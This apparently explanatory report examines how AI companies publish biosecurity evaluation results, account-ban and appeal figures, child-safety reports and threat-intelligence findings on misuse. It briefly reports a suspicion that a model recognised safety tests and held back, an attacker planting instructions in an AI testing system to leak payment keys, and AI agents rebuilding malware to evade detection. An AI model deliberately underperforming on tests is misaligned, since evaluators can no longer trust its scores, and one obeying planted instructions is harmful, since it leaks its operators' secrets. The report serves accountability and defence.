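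Some of the 28 items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 applied to any one test. Of those 23, eight were fully met by at least one company, another eight were only partly met by any company, and the remaining seven were not met at all. Individual tests did much worse than this combined total.

| Report | Items at least partly met for its best-reported test | A strength | A gap |
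|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 | Explained how OpenAI had changed a published test from multiple choice to open-ended questions | Didn't explain how the answer format affected its virology score |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | Gave thresholds for individual tests | No sample from a private 33-question test on biological weapons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | Gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology score | No human expert scores |

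Reporting also varied within companies. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 items for one o3 test but only 8 of 22 for another.

Adding the missing expert scores made Google's results look very different. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and showed that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. For this reason, the standard also includes an item on differences between the human test and the AI test.

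All three companies did poorly at reporting examples of test material and detailed elicitation conditions. Anthropic described its private test as covering knowledge of biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Readers can't tell from this whether the questions asked for isolated facts or a long piece of planning, and a model that can do the second is much more dangerous. The companies gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough for a reader to judge whether better prompts or more attempts would have raised the score.

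None of the companies clearly stated what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. Anthropic's thresholds for individual tests helped, but readers also needed to know how many tests a model would have to fail or pass, and in what combination. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance a set of results that would point to a higher risk. Companies could revise the set later, so it wouldn't bind them to a formula.

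OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model could give such help. This was sensible, but it is hard to know what evidence should lower a rating that was not based on a particular finding. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. If OpenAI had published its conditions for the rating, outsiders could have asked which of them had changed.

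### How one virology score can mislead

In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 scored 59%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for a much newer OpenAI model, which SecureBio tested itself. By these scores, OpenAI's models seem to have barely improved at virology in 19 months.

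The two scores come from different versions of the test. OpenAI asked o3 to pick a single correct answer from a list, while SecureBio recommends asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. On the harder version o3 scored 44%, according to Reed and colleagues. If SecureBio used its recommended version again for GPT-6.2 Astra, the improvement over o3 was about 17 points. The easier version also showed no difference between o3 and its predecessor, o1. Both scored 59% on it, but o1 scored only 35% on the harder version.

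GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61%, nearly three times the PhD-level experts' 21.6%. Without that baseline, its score could look mediocre. The fair figure for o3 is 44%, about twice the expert score, because the experts took the harder version of the test. Using o3's 59% from the easier version would exaggerate its lead.

SecureBio's 61% figure also excludes questions that the model refused to answer, and it comes from a version with OpenAI's biology filters turned off. It estimates the model's knowledge, and an ordinary ChatGPT user would get less help.

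Refusals can decide whether a score crosses a threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes a test of hazardous biological knowledge that OpenAI gave to GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life-science organisations. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and refused 9.4% of the questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% and refused 29.2%. The two models have the same weights, and OpenAI did no extra training for the biology version, so the gap in scores must come mostly from the difference in refusals.

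OpenAI then counted each refusal as a correct answer, because safety training might be hiding what the model knows. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3% to 85.0%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for High on this test. Leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio does, would have given roughly 84%. The higher figures are more useful for judging danger, so a reader who saw only the 78.3%, with no explanation, would have put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

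### OpenAI's reporting since then

Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had generally become more detailed over time. They warned against treating three reports as typical of current practice. Their findings on Google, for example, are based on one report from June 2025.

OpenAI now reports more of what STREAM calls for on some items. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate sections for the biology tests that bear on its High threshold and those that bear on Critical, the highest level. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was beginning to prepare for a model that reaches Critical.

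OpenAI gives several details of how it built Bio-Probe, a new exploratory test, in a description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The model reads about a biology experiment and estimates how likely it is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made the results public. Readers can therefore see that the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, and that the test is too small for a slight difference between two models to mean much.

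There has been progress on elicitation too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced single scores with curves showing how scores change as a model spends more effort on reasoning. OpenAI explained the following month that it ran its capability tests at maximum effort, to estimate the most the model could do, and its other safety tests at the lowest settings, because most people use those. Readers still need to know which prompts and tools each test used. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on a test called World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2%, Infobae reports, because that model had used web search and the models in the comparison had not. The change was small, but it came eight weeks after release, so people judging the model at launch had only the original figure. OpenAI published the correction in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also records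 a fix to misconfigured health tests.

The hardest item to satisfy is still stating what result would change the decision. Sequitur Research, an outside group, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could do alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. The same project would have taken several weeks of real work. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it did not yet have an indicative threshold for a concerning result.

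According to thezvi, Sequitur found large improvements, while scores on OpenAI's own tests for the High threshold fell slightly. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Running a long laboratory project may also take different skills from answering biology questions, and perhaps only the laboratory skills improved much. OpenAI had not worked out how large a gain would be worrying on the test that showed the largest gains.

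### Security and secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some test material private. Somebody may learn something harmful from a question about how to fix a failed experiment on a dangerous virus, and almost certainly would from the correct answer. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. Details of how testers drew out a model's abilities could help rival companies or people trying to get dangerous answers.

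But these reasons apply to only a few of the 28 items. The number of questions, the number of runs and the experts' average score would not help someone build a weapon. Companies can often copy such facts from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Security concerns could explain why Anthropic gave no example from its private test, but they are a poor explanation for why Google left out expert scores.

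For sensitive questions, McCaslin and colleagues recommend publishing one example with the dangerous parts redacted. Publishing a single question adds little to the risk that future models will learn the answers. Their invented sample omits the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see that the question calls for a long written protocol and that the missing steps run to about 600 words. The sample also includes a difficulty ranking, which guards against a company showing only its easiest question.

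When even that would reveal too much, a company can show the full material in confidence to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report. A company gets credit for this under the standard. This works well for checking whether the testers made a serious effort at elicitation, because a competent outsider can judge that from the records. It works less well for checking whether a test resembles a real threat, because experts disagree about that and the public hears from only one reviewer.

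OpenAI faced an extreme form of this problem with GPT-6.2 Astra. It asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would give them ideas for new biological threats, using short, open-ended prompts like those a beginner might write. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. The card gives their overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats, a passage Turner quotes. OpenAI was right to withhold the ideas, since even a failed one might lead to something dangerous. But two people's verdict is hard to weigh without knowing how long they tried and what they would have counted as novel, and those details would be much less risky to publish.

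SecureBio's work on the same model shows how much more outsiders can establish when they have access and permission to publish. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards, and SecureBio chose its own methods. In one test, it asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. An early version with the external filters turned off refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had blocked every request, but people sometimes get past filters, so the model's own refusals matter.

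SecureBio published those refusal rates but not the requests. It has also published results unfavorable to the developer. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that this earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

The GPT-6.2 report also gives dates, which help in assessing another STREAM item, the time a company allows for interpreting results before release. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The company received the early findings in time to fix the refusals but had only four days to consider the final report.

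## Anthropic's counts of banned accounts, appeals and child-safety reports

SecureBio could count how often GPT-6.2 Astra refused harmful requests because it had written the requests itself. Once a model is on sale, users write the requests, and almost nobody outside the company sees them. Anthropic's main regular account of how people break its rules is the half-yearly enforcement report on its Transparency Hub. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

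### How Anthropic detects abuse

Anthropic runs several safeguard classifiers during conversations with Claude, each built to detect one type of harm. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), these classifiers are Claude models that Anthropic has given special instructions or fine-tuned for the job. They must process trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), so Anthropic tries to limit the computing power they use and the number of harmless conversations it interferes with.

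Anthropic can respond to a classifier's flag without banning the account. If someone seems to be trying to write spam or malware, it can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in limited cases, stop Claude from answering. It also looks for repeated violations by the same account, and may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. Separate defences are meant to stop people from creating accounts fraudulently.

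Some abuse becomes visible only over many conversations. A request for one political comment looks harmless, but thousands of such requests from one account may be part of an influence operation. Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyses the summaries for signs of abuse across the whole account. Its investigators also look for organised abusers. In an older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, Anthropic said that human reviewers decide difficult cases and regularly audit the classifiers.

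Anthropic uses a different process for images of child sexual abuse. It computes a numerical fingerprint, called a hash, of each image a user sends and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images in a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). If an image matches, Anthropic gives NCMEC information about the image and the account. It also notifies the user, who can write back to dispute the match, according to Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (2026).

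Hash matching finds only images that are already in the database. Anthropic wrote in *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (May 2025) that it was still looking for suitable technology to detect new ones. It has since added a classifier for new images, and in July 2026 it published a separate count of the reports that came from the classifier.

### Bans and appeals

The first three columns of figures come from successive versions of the hub, most recently the one Anthropic published in July 2026. The percentages are calculated from those figures.

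| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

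Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, so the share of bans that people appealed hardly changed. Overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in early 2026, but would have overturned about 13,000 if appeals had kept succeeding at the earlier rate.

The percentages are approximate, because someone who appealed in January may have lost the account in December, and Anthropic may not have decided a June appeal until July. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of appeals still waiting, but *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, its help page for banned users, says replies are taking longer than normal. If there was a large backlog at the end of June, more than 10.6% of the appeals that staff had decided were successful.

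Outsiders can't tell from the published figures what share of Anthropic's bans were correct (their precision), because roughly 96% were never appealed. Overturned bans amount to 0.4% of all bans, so precision would be 99.6% if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. If Anthropic was wrong about the unappealed bans as often as about the appealed ones, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, and precision was about 89%. The 1.2 million figure is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and the makers of fake accounts often won't bother. But precision could be below 89% if staff wrongly rejected many appeals. The share of abusers Anthropic catches (its sensitivity) is even harder to judge, because the count includes only those it caught.

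A company that rarely banned the wrong person would reject most appeals, so a low success rate can mean that most bans were correct. The Chinese article *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, October 2026) instead took the 10.5% success rate as a sign that appealing was nearly pointless.

### Why bans might have risen eightfold

Some of the increase may be due to growth. Anthropic doesn't publish its number of accounts on the hub, so readers can't calculate what share it banned. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times the figure a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, while bans in the first half of the year were nearly 17 times the figure a year earlier. Revenue is a poor substitute for a count of accounts, because one large business can pay as much as thousands of individuals, but its rise suggests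 that Anthropic would have banned many more people anyway. Growth doesn't explain why appeals became three times as likely to succeed.

A more worrying possibility is that Anthropic wrongly banned more accounts. It might have lowered the cut-off on a classifier, for instance, or begun acting automatically on flags that staff used to check. The rise in successful appeals fits this explanation, but the steady rate of appeals fits it less well. Wrongly banned customers have more reason to appeal than spammers do, so more wrongful bans should have raised the rate.

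It might not have done so if the number of fake accounts rose at the same time. One person can register many accounts, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing that some users may return through replacement accounts. If Anthropic bans each replacement, one persistent customer can add dozens of bans to the total. Fake accounts alone would probably have reduced both the rate of appeals and their chance of success, so they can't be the whole explanation. There would also have to be an enormous number of them. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* describes a campaign to copy Claude's abilities in which Anthropic found more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, equal to about 0.03% of the half-year's bans.

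The grounds for bans are another possible cause. In the hub's first two versions, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. In January 2026, it referred more broadly to its policies, including its consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people can use its products. Someone in an unsupported country can therefore lose an account without asking Claude for anything harmful.

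The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though, because the wider wording was already there when Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, before the big jump. An older Anthropic help page, *Trust and Safety Warnings and Appeals*, also listed unsupported locations and breaches of the terms of service as reasons for a ban. Anthropic may have always banned people on these grounds and counted those bans, in which case only the description changed. It may instead have left those bans out of its early counts, or it may have enforced old rules much more strictly in 2026.

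In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restriction to organisations more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organisations operate, according to CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. The change applied to organisations, so it probably accounts for few of the millions of extra bans.

Stricter enforcement of rules about location or age could explain the successful appeals as well as the extra bans. Anthropic lists use by people under 18 among its reasons for banning accounts in *Identity verification on Claude*, and its staff can consult identity records when they review an appeal. A passport can prove that a banned user is an adult, which makes a mistaken age ban easier to overturn than a mistaken ban for writing malware. If age bans made up a larger share of the total, more mistaken bans would be overturned on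 appeal even if the classifiers for dangerous requests were as precise as before.

Finally, Anthropic may have changed how it handles appeals. On its older help page, it asked people to fill in a form with their account details, but it now requires them to log in with the banned account first. That could deter people with weak cases or prevent some people with good ones from appealing. Staff may also have become more lenient. Anthropic doesn't publish the standard they apply, so a rise in successful appeals could mean that more bans were mistaken or that reviews improved.

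Several of these changes may have happened at once, and the totals alone aren't enough to separate them. Anthropic could remove much of the uncertainty by breaking down the bans by reason, account age and whether the customer had ever paid. It would be alarming if a million long-standing paying customers had been banned, but a million accounts banned within minutes of registration would probably have been created in bulk. ASI 启示录 relays complaints from both new and paying users. One user reportedly lost an account 15 minutes after creating it, without having sent a message. Another reportedly lost a paid plan on 3 October and was told only that the account had violated the usage policy. Both complaints are unverified, and the 3 October ban falls outside the period covered by the 11.4 million figure.

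Even a breakdown of bans by reason would give little idea of how much misuse took place, because a free account that sends two messages counts the same as a large customer. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Mint suggests this probably includes revenue from other AI companies training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic told investors the estimate could change as its monitoring improved, and that it had expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September. The next count of bans may therefore rise even if people misuse Claude no more than before.

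### Reports to NCMEC

US companies that know of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to NCMEC, as Anthropic tells its customers in *Child safety guidance for developers*. Because companies only have to report material they know about, a company that searches more thoroughly will usually report more.

Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches, 2,018 came from the classifier for new images, and 193 were about grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254 reports, which are less than 2% of the total. They might be follow-ups to earlier reports, or cases that fit none of the three types.

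The earlier totals were much lower, at 421 for the second half of 2024, 613 for the first half of 2025 and 5,005 for the second half of 2025. These were counts of pieces of content, whereas the 2026 figure is a count of reports. One report can include several images, and a company can report the same image more than once.

OpenAI publishes both the number of reports and the number of pieces of content, which can grow at different rates. It made 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, according to TechStory. A year later, it made 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces. Reports had increased 79-fold and pieces of content only 23-fold. OpenAI says its count of reports includes supplements, which it files when it has more information about an especially serious case. Readers therefore can't be sure from Anthropic's figures of 5,005 and 15,079 that the number tripled.

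There probably was still a large increase, and the new classifier doesn't account for most of it. In early 2026, hash matches alone produced more than twice as many reports as the total number of pieces of content counted in the previous half-year. Anthropic used hash matching throughout both periods. More people may have been uploading known abuse images, or Anthropic may have been checking more of what they uploaded.

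OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's count. The ratio doesn't measure how dangerous ChatGPT is to children compared with Claude. OpenAI has offered products that produce photorealistic images or video, which Claude does not. The companies also have different numbers of users, and neither gives a number of users or uploads alongside its reports. Anthropic's hash matching covers its own services, while partners that offer Claude on their platforms do their own screening.

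The companies' checks may also differ. In its report on 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI said it compares all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services with known abuse material and runs them through classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. When a classifier flags something new, a human moderator looks at it before OpenAI reports it. Anthropic doesn't say on the hub whether a person checks its classifier's 2,018 finds. Human review matters because a false alarm means telling the authorities that an innocent person may have uploaded abuse images.

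In *The Work Never Stops*, its review of 2025, NCMEC counted more than 133,000 reports that had some connection to generative AI but lacked enough information to show how anyone had used the technology. That figure isn't specific to Anthropic or OpenAI, but it means that a company's report total can grow without giving investigators much more usable information.

### What European law requires on error rates

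Neither company has to include the precision of its bans in its voluntary figures, but EU law comes closer to requiring it. Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, online services must report any automated moderation they use, with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Services have had to publish such a report at least once a year since 17 February 2024, according to the European Commission, and small firms are mostly exempt. Services that the Commission classes as very large must report twice a year. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Anthropic calculated that it was well below that in the six months to October 2025.

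The law lets companies interpret "accuracy" in many ways. If one message in a thousand breaks the rules, a filter that never flags anything would classify 99.9% of messages correctly but catch no abuse. A company could also report the share of its decisions that it later reversed, but this would not measure the abuse it missed or the mistakes nobody appealed.

OpenAI's report on 2024 has a section headed with the law's phrase, but that section gives no error rate. OpenAI wrote that it typically relied on manual review for violations that could lead to a closed account, and that experts regularly checked the reviewers' performance. For its automated moderation of GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build, it reported that a new model had improved by 42% on an internal test that measured precision and sensitivity together over a range of cut-offs.

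A relative improvement doesn't show how often the system is wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rise from 0.3 to 0.43 is about 42%, and so is a rise from 0.5 to 0.71. The result also came from a test set, and precision would be lower in ordinary use if violations are rarer there.

The Commission has since tried to make the reports easier to compare. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set out a common template, with accuracy indicators in the numerical part. Companies had to start collecting data for it in July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed spreadsheets based on the template, with a written document explaining them.

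Neither written document gives an error rate. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic describes its classifiers and hash matching in much the same terms as elsewhere. The report covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, including its search provider's blocking of illegal web addresses. Anthropic adds that the template doesn't always suit a service like Claude. The European figures can't be used to check the worldwide count of bans because they cover a different period and only part of one product.

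Figures reported in a common template can still be misread without the company's explanations. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI says it recorded warnings under the heading for suspensions of service, and counted each action separately when it took several over one piece of content. Someone who read only the spreadsheet could mistake a warning for a suspension. OpenAI also cautions that the data may not be comparable with data from other services or from its own earlier reports.

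In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate or proportionate, and that regulators should want precision and recall. Davy doubts that the basic reports will include these measures and expects them, if at all, from closer scrutiny of the very largest services. By its own figures, Anthropic is too small to face that scrutiny.

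Anthropic could publish a useful estimate of the precision of its bans without waiting for a regulator. Reviewers could take a random sample of 1,000 bans, including ones that nobody appealed, and decide each case again without knowing the original reason. If they found that 10% were wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a system in which one ban in ten is wrong from one in which one ban in 250 is wrong. Publishing the estimate would not help abusers avoid detection.

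## Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

Threat reports describe what some banned users were trying to do. OpenAI began publishing these reports in February 2024 and had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026.

### How an investigation runs

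An investigation starts with a lead, often from the company's own classifiers but sometimes from outside. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), OpenAI says a tip from Meta led it to an operation that praised Russia in African media. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic credits OpenAI with a tip about political posts in Kenya.

Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. New identities are easy to create, so investigators compare details that are harder to change, such as shared servers or instructions that recur word for word. For example, about 70 news sites that appeared independent all ran on one hosting set-up, which Anthropic traced to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency.

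Attribution, or working out who is behind the accounts, relies on many small clues. OpenAI doubted that one consultancy was in Hong Kong because its staff wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China and kept mainland office hours. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers but named their own institutions in conversations with Claude. Some conclusions are tentative, such as Anthropic's low-confidence assessment that the person behind an operation against Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an official.

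The company bans the accounts, adjusts its detection to catch the same people if they return, and may pass web addresses and other identifying details to other companies or the authorities. The public report can come much later. Anthropic described the French agency's network a year after the network's sites had posted nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

An AI company can see an operation while people are still preparing it, whereas a social network usually sees it once the posts are circulating. But the AI company can no longer see the material after the user copies it elsewhere, and has to search the open web to find out what happened to it.

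### A campaign against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia and is now Japan's prime minister. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. The plan included posing as foreign residents to send complaints to Japanese politicians and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on it.

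At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report listed hashtags the operators had launched, including an odd Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont".

Until then, OpenAI's only evidence was the user's own account. Its investigators searched for the hashtag and found it in posts from late October onward on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, alongside memes on the themes in the plan. In November a more idiomatic version of the phrase appeared. One YouTube channel used both versions on copies of the same video, which suggests that the operators had corrected their Japanese. None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

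The user was probably describing their own campaign rather than somebody else's, because they had asked for a plan two weeks earlier. The campaign had very little visible effect. No video on the YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably saw only part of it, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

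The user's other status reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics. OpenAI could match some of this to outside evidence. For example, the user described spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported on rumours of his death in 2023. OpenAI could not confirm a claim that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident.

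By the user's own count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments. The low engagement figure is more believable because people writing status reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate their success.

The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) is accurate only about the plan. ChatGPT did edit the status reports, which was most of what the user wanted, and its refusal to help with the plan did not stop the campaign.

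### Judging an operation's effect

Both companies rate most influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale published by the Brookings Institution. It ranks an operation by how far its content spreads.

| Category | Rough meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the operation's own circle | Kenyan political tweets written in batches of 50 |
| Two | Several platforms, but no sign of a real audience | The French agency's 70 news sites, with at least 8,913 articles |
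| Three | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | A fake think tank promoted from Russia |
| Four | Content reaches mainstream media | Daily Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
| Five and Six | Broad public attention or an effect on policy | None in the 2026 reports discussed here |

The scale measures distribution, not persuasion. OpenAI gave a low Four to a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina because regional news sites had published some of its articles, even though its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions.

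A rating also doesn't show how much AI contributed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts. They copied most of the website's content from elsewhere on the internet, including 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked.

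In another Russian case, one prompt had produced seven tweets, and OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the tweets all came from the same prompt, the difference in reach probably had more to do with the accounts than with the AI.

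Scams are harder to rate. OpenAI's evidence on a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men came mainly from the scammers' own messages, which suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day. Anthropic had better data on a Chinese studio's dating apps because Claude was writing the messages. Anthropic counted at least 25,000 people who talked to AI personas over two weeks, but this count doesn't show how much money they lost.

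### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven harm areas. The table gives one case from each area, as Anthropic describes it.

| Harm area | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A Russian-speaking operator spied on Ukrainian and European targets | Stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts |
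| Influence operations | An Istanbul company sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections | Ran about 1,000 fake accounts, with no sign of a real audience |
| Surveillance | A consultant built a phone-interception system for Mali's intelligence service | Covers about 25 million SIM cards |
| Scams and fraud | A Chinese studio filled more than 20 dating apps with AI personas | Reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
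| Biological misuse | Researchers sought help with a grant to make chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | A classifier blocked the request, but the research continued |
| Conventional weapons | A group in northern Yemen wrote guidance software for rockets | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Distillation (training one model on another's answers), done covertly | Alibaba extracted Claude's reasoning to train its own models | More than 151 million exchanges in three months |

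The people in these cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models except in one distillation case. Safeguards are probably part of the reason. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Abusers also had less opportunity, because Fable had been on sale only since June and Mythos was open only to vetted customers.

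Anthropic did not claim that the scientists in its five "biological misuse" cases intended harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). In two other cases, researchers were redesigning toxins or venoms for largely medical purposes. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from unsupported countries.

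### The 832 accounts

Anthropic's staff had tried a more statistical approach in June. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted the activity of 832 banned accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They found that 560 of them (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Some headlines reported this as 67% of banned accounts aiding cyberattacks.

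Anthropic banned the 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and Guru and colleagues selected them because those accounts had enough detail to match against the catalogue. The 67% therefore can't be applied to the other accounts Anthropic banned. The 832 were fewer than one in 1,700 of all the accounts it banned during the study period, since it banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 alone.

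"Aiding cyberattacks" is also too strong, because someone can write malware and never use it. Guru and colleagues designed their risk score to register a person who built working malware even if there was no known victim. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) correctly reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts used AI to write malware.

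The 67% figure may be too high even for hackers. Someone who builds software over many sessions leaves more detail to analyse than someone who asks for a single phishing email, and 80% of the people in the study had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The selection also affects the study's main trend. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also conclude that more attackers are using AI. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from a rising share within a selected group.

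### Does AI create new methods of attack?

In the full version of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that attackers were using new tactics or that its models had given them novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the cyber cases in its September 2026 report. Attackers still relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, but AI had greatly reduced the effort involved.

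Some of Anthropic's own cases raise doubts about that conclusion. A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and broke into at least four sites. A group in China that included two undergraduates had Claude search network equipment for unknown flaws, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The Russian-speaking spy had AI agents check whether security products could detect the operation's malware, then rebuild the malware until the products could no longer detect it.

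The claim holds if "method" means a general type of technique, since attackers were looking for unknown flaws and reworking their malware long before AI. But this is only mildly reassuring, because automatic rebuilding could remove much of the time defenders used to gain when they learned to recognise a piece of malware and the attacker had to rework it.

Other attacks could not have existed without AI. One Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then revealed the keys the company used to pay for AI models. The criminal tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Covert distillation also depends on AI, because it requires a capable model to copy.

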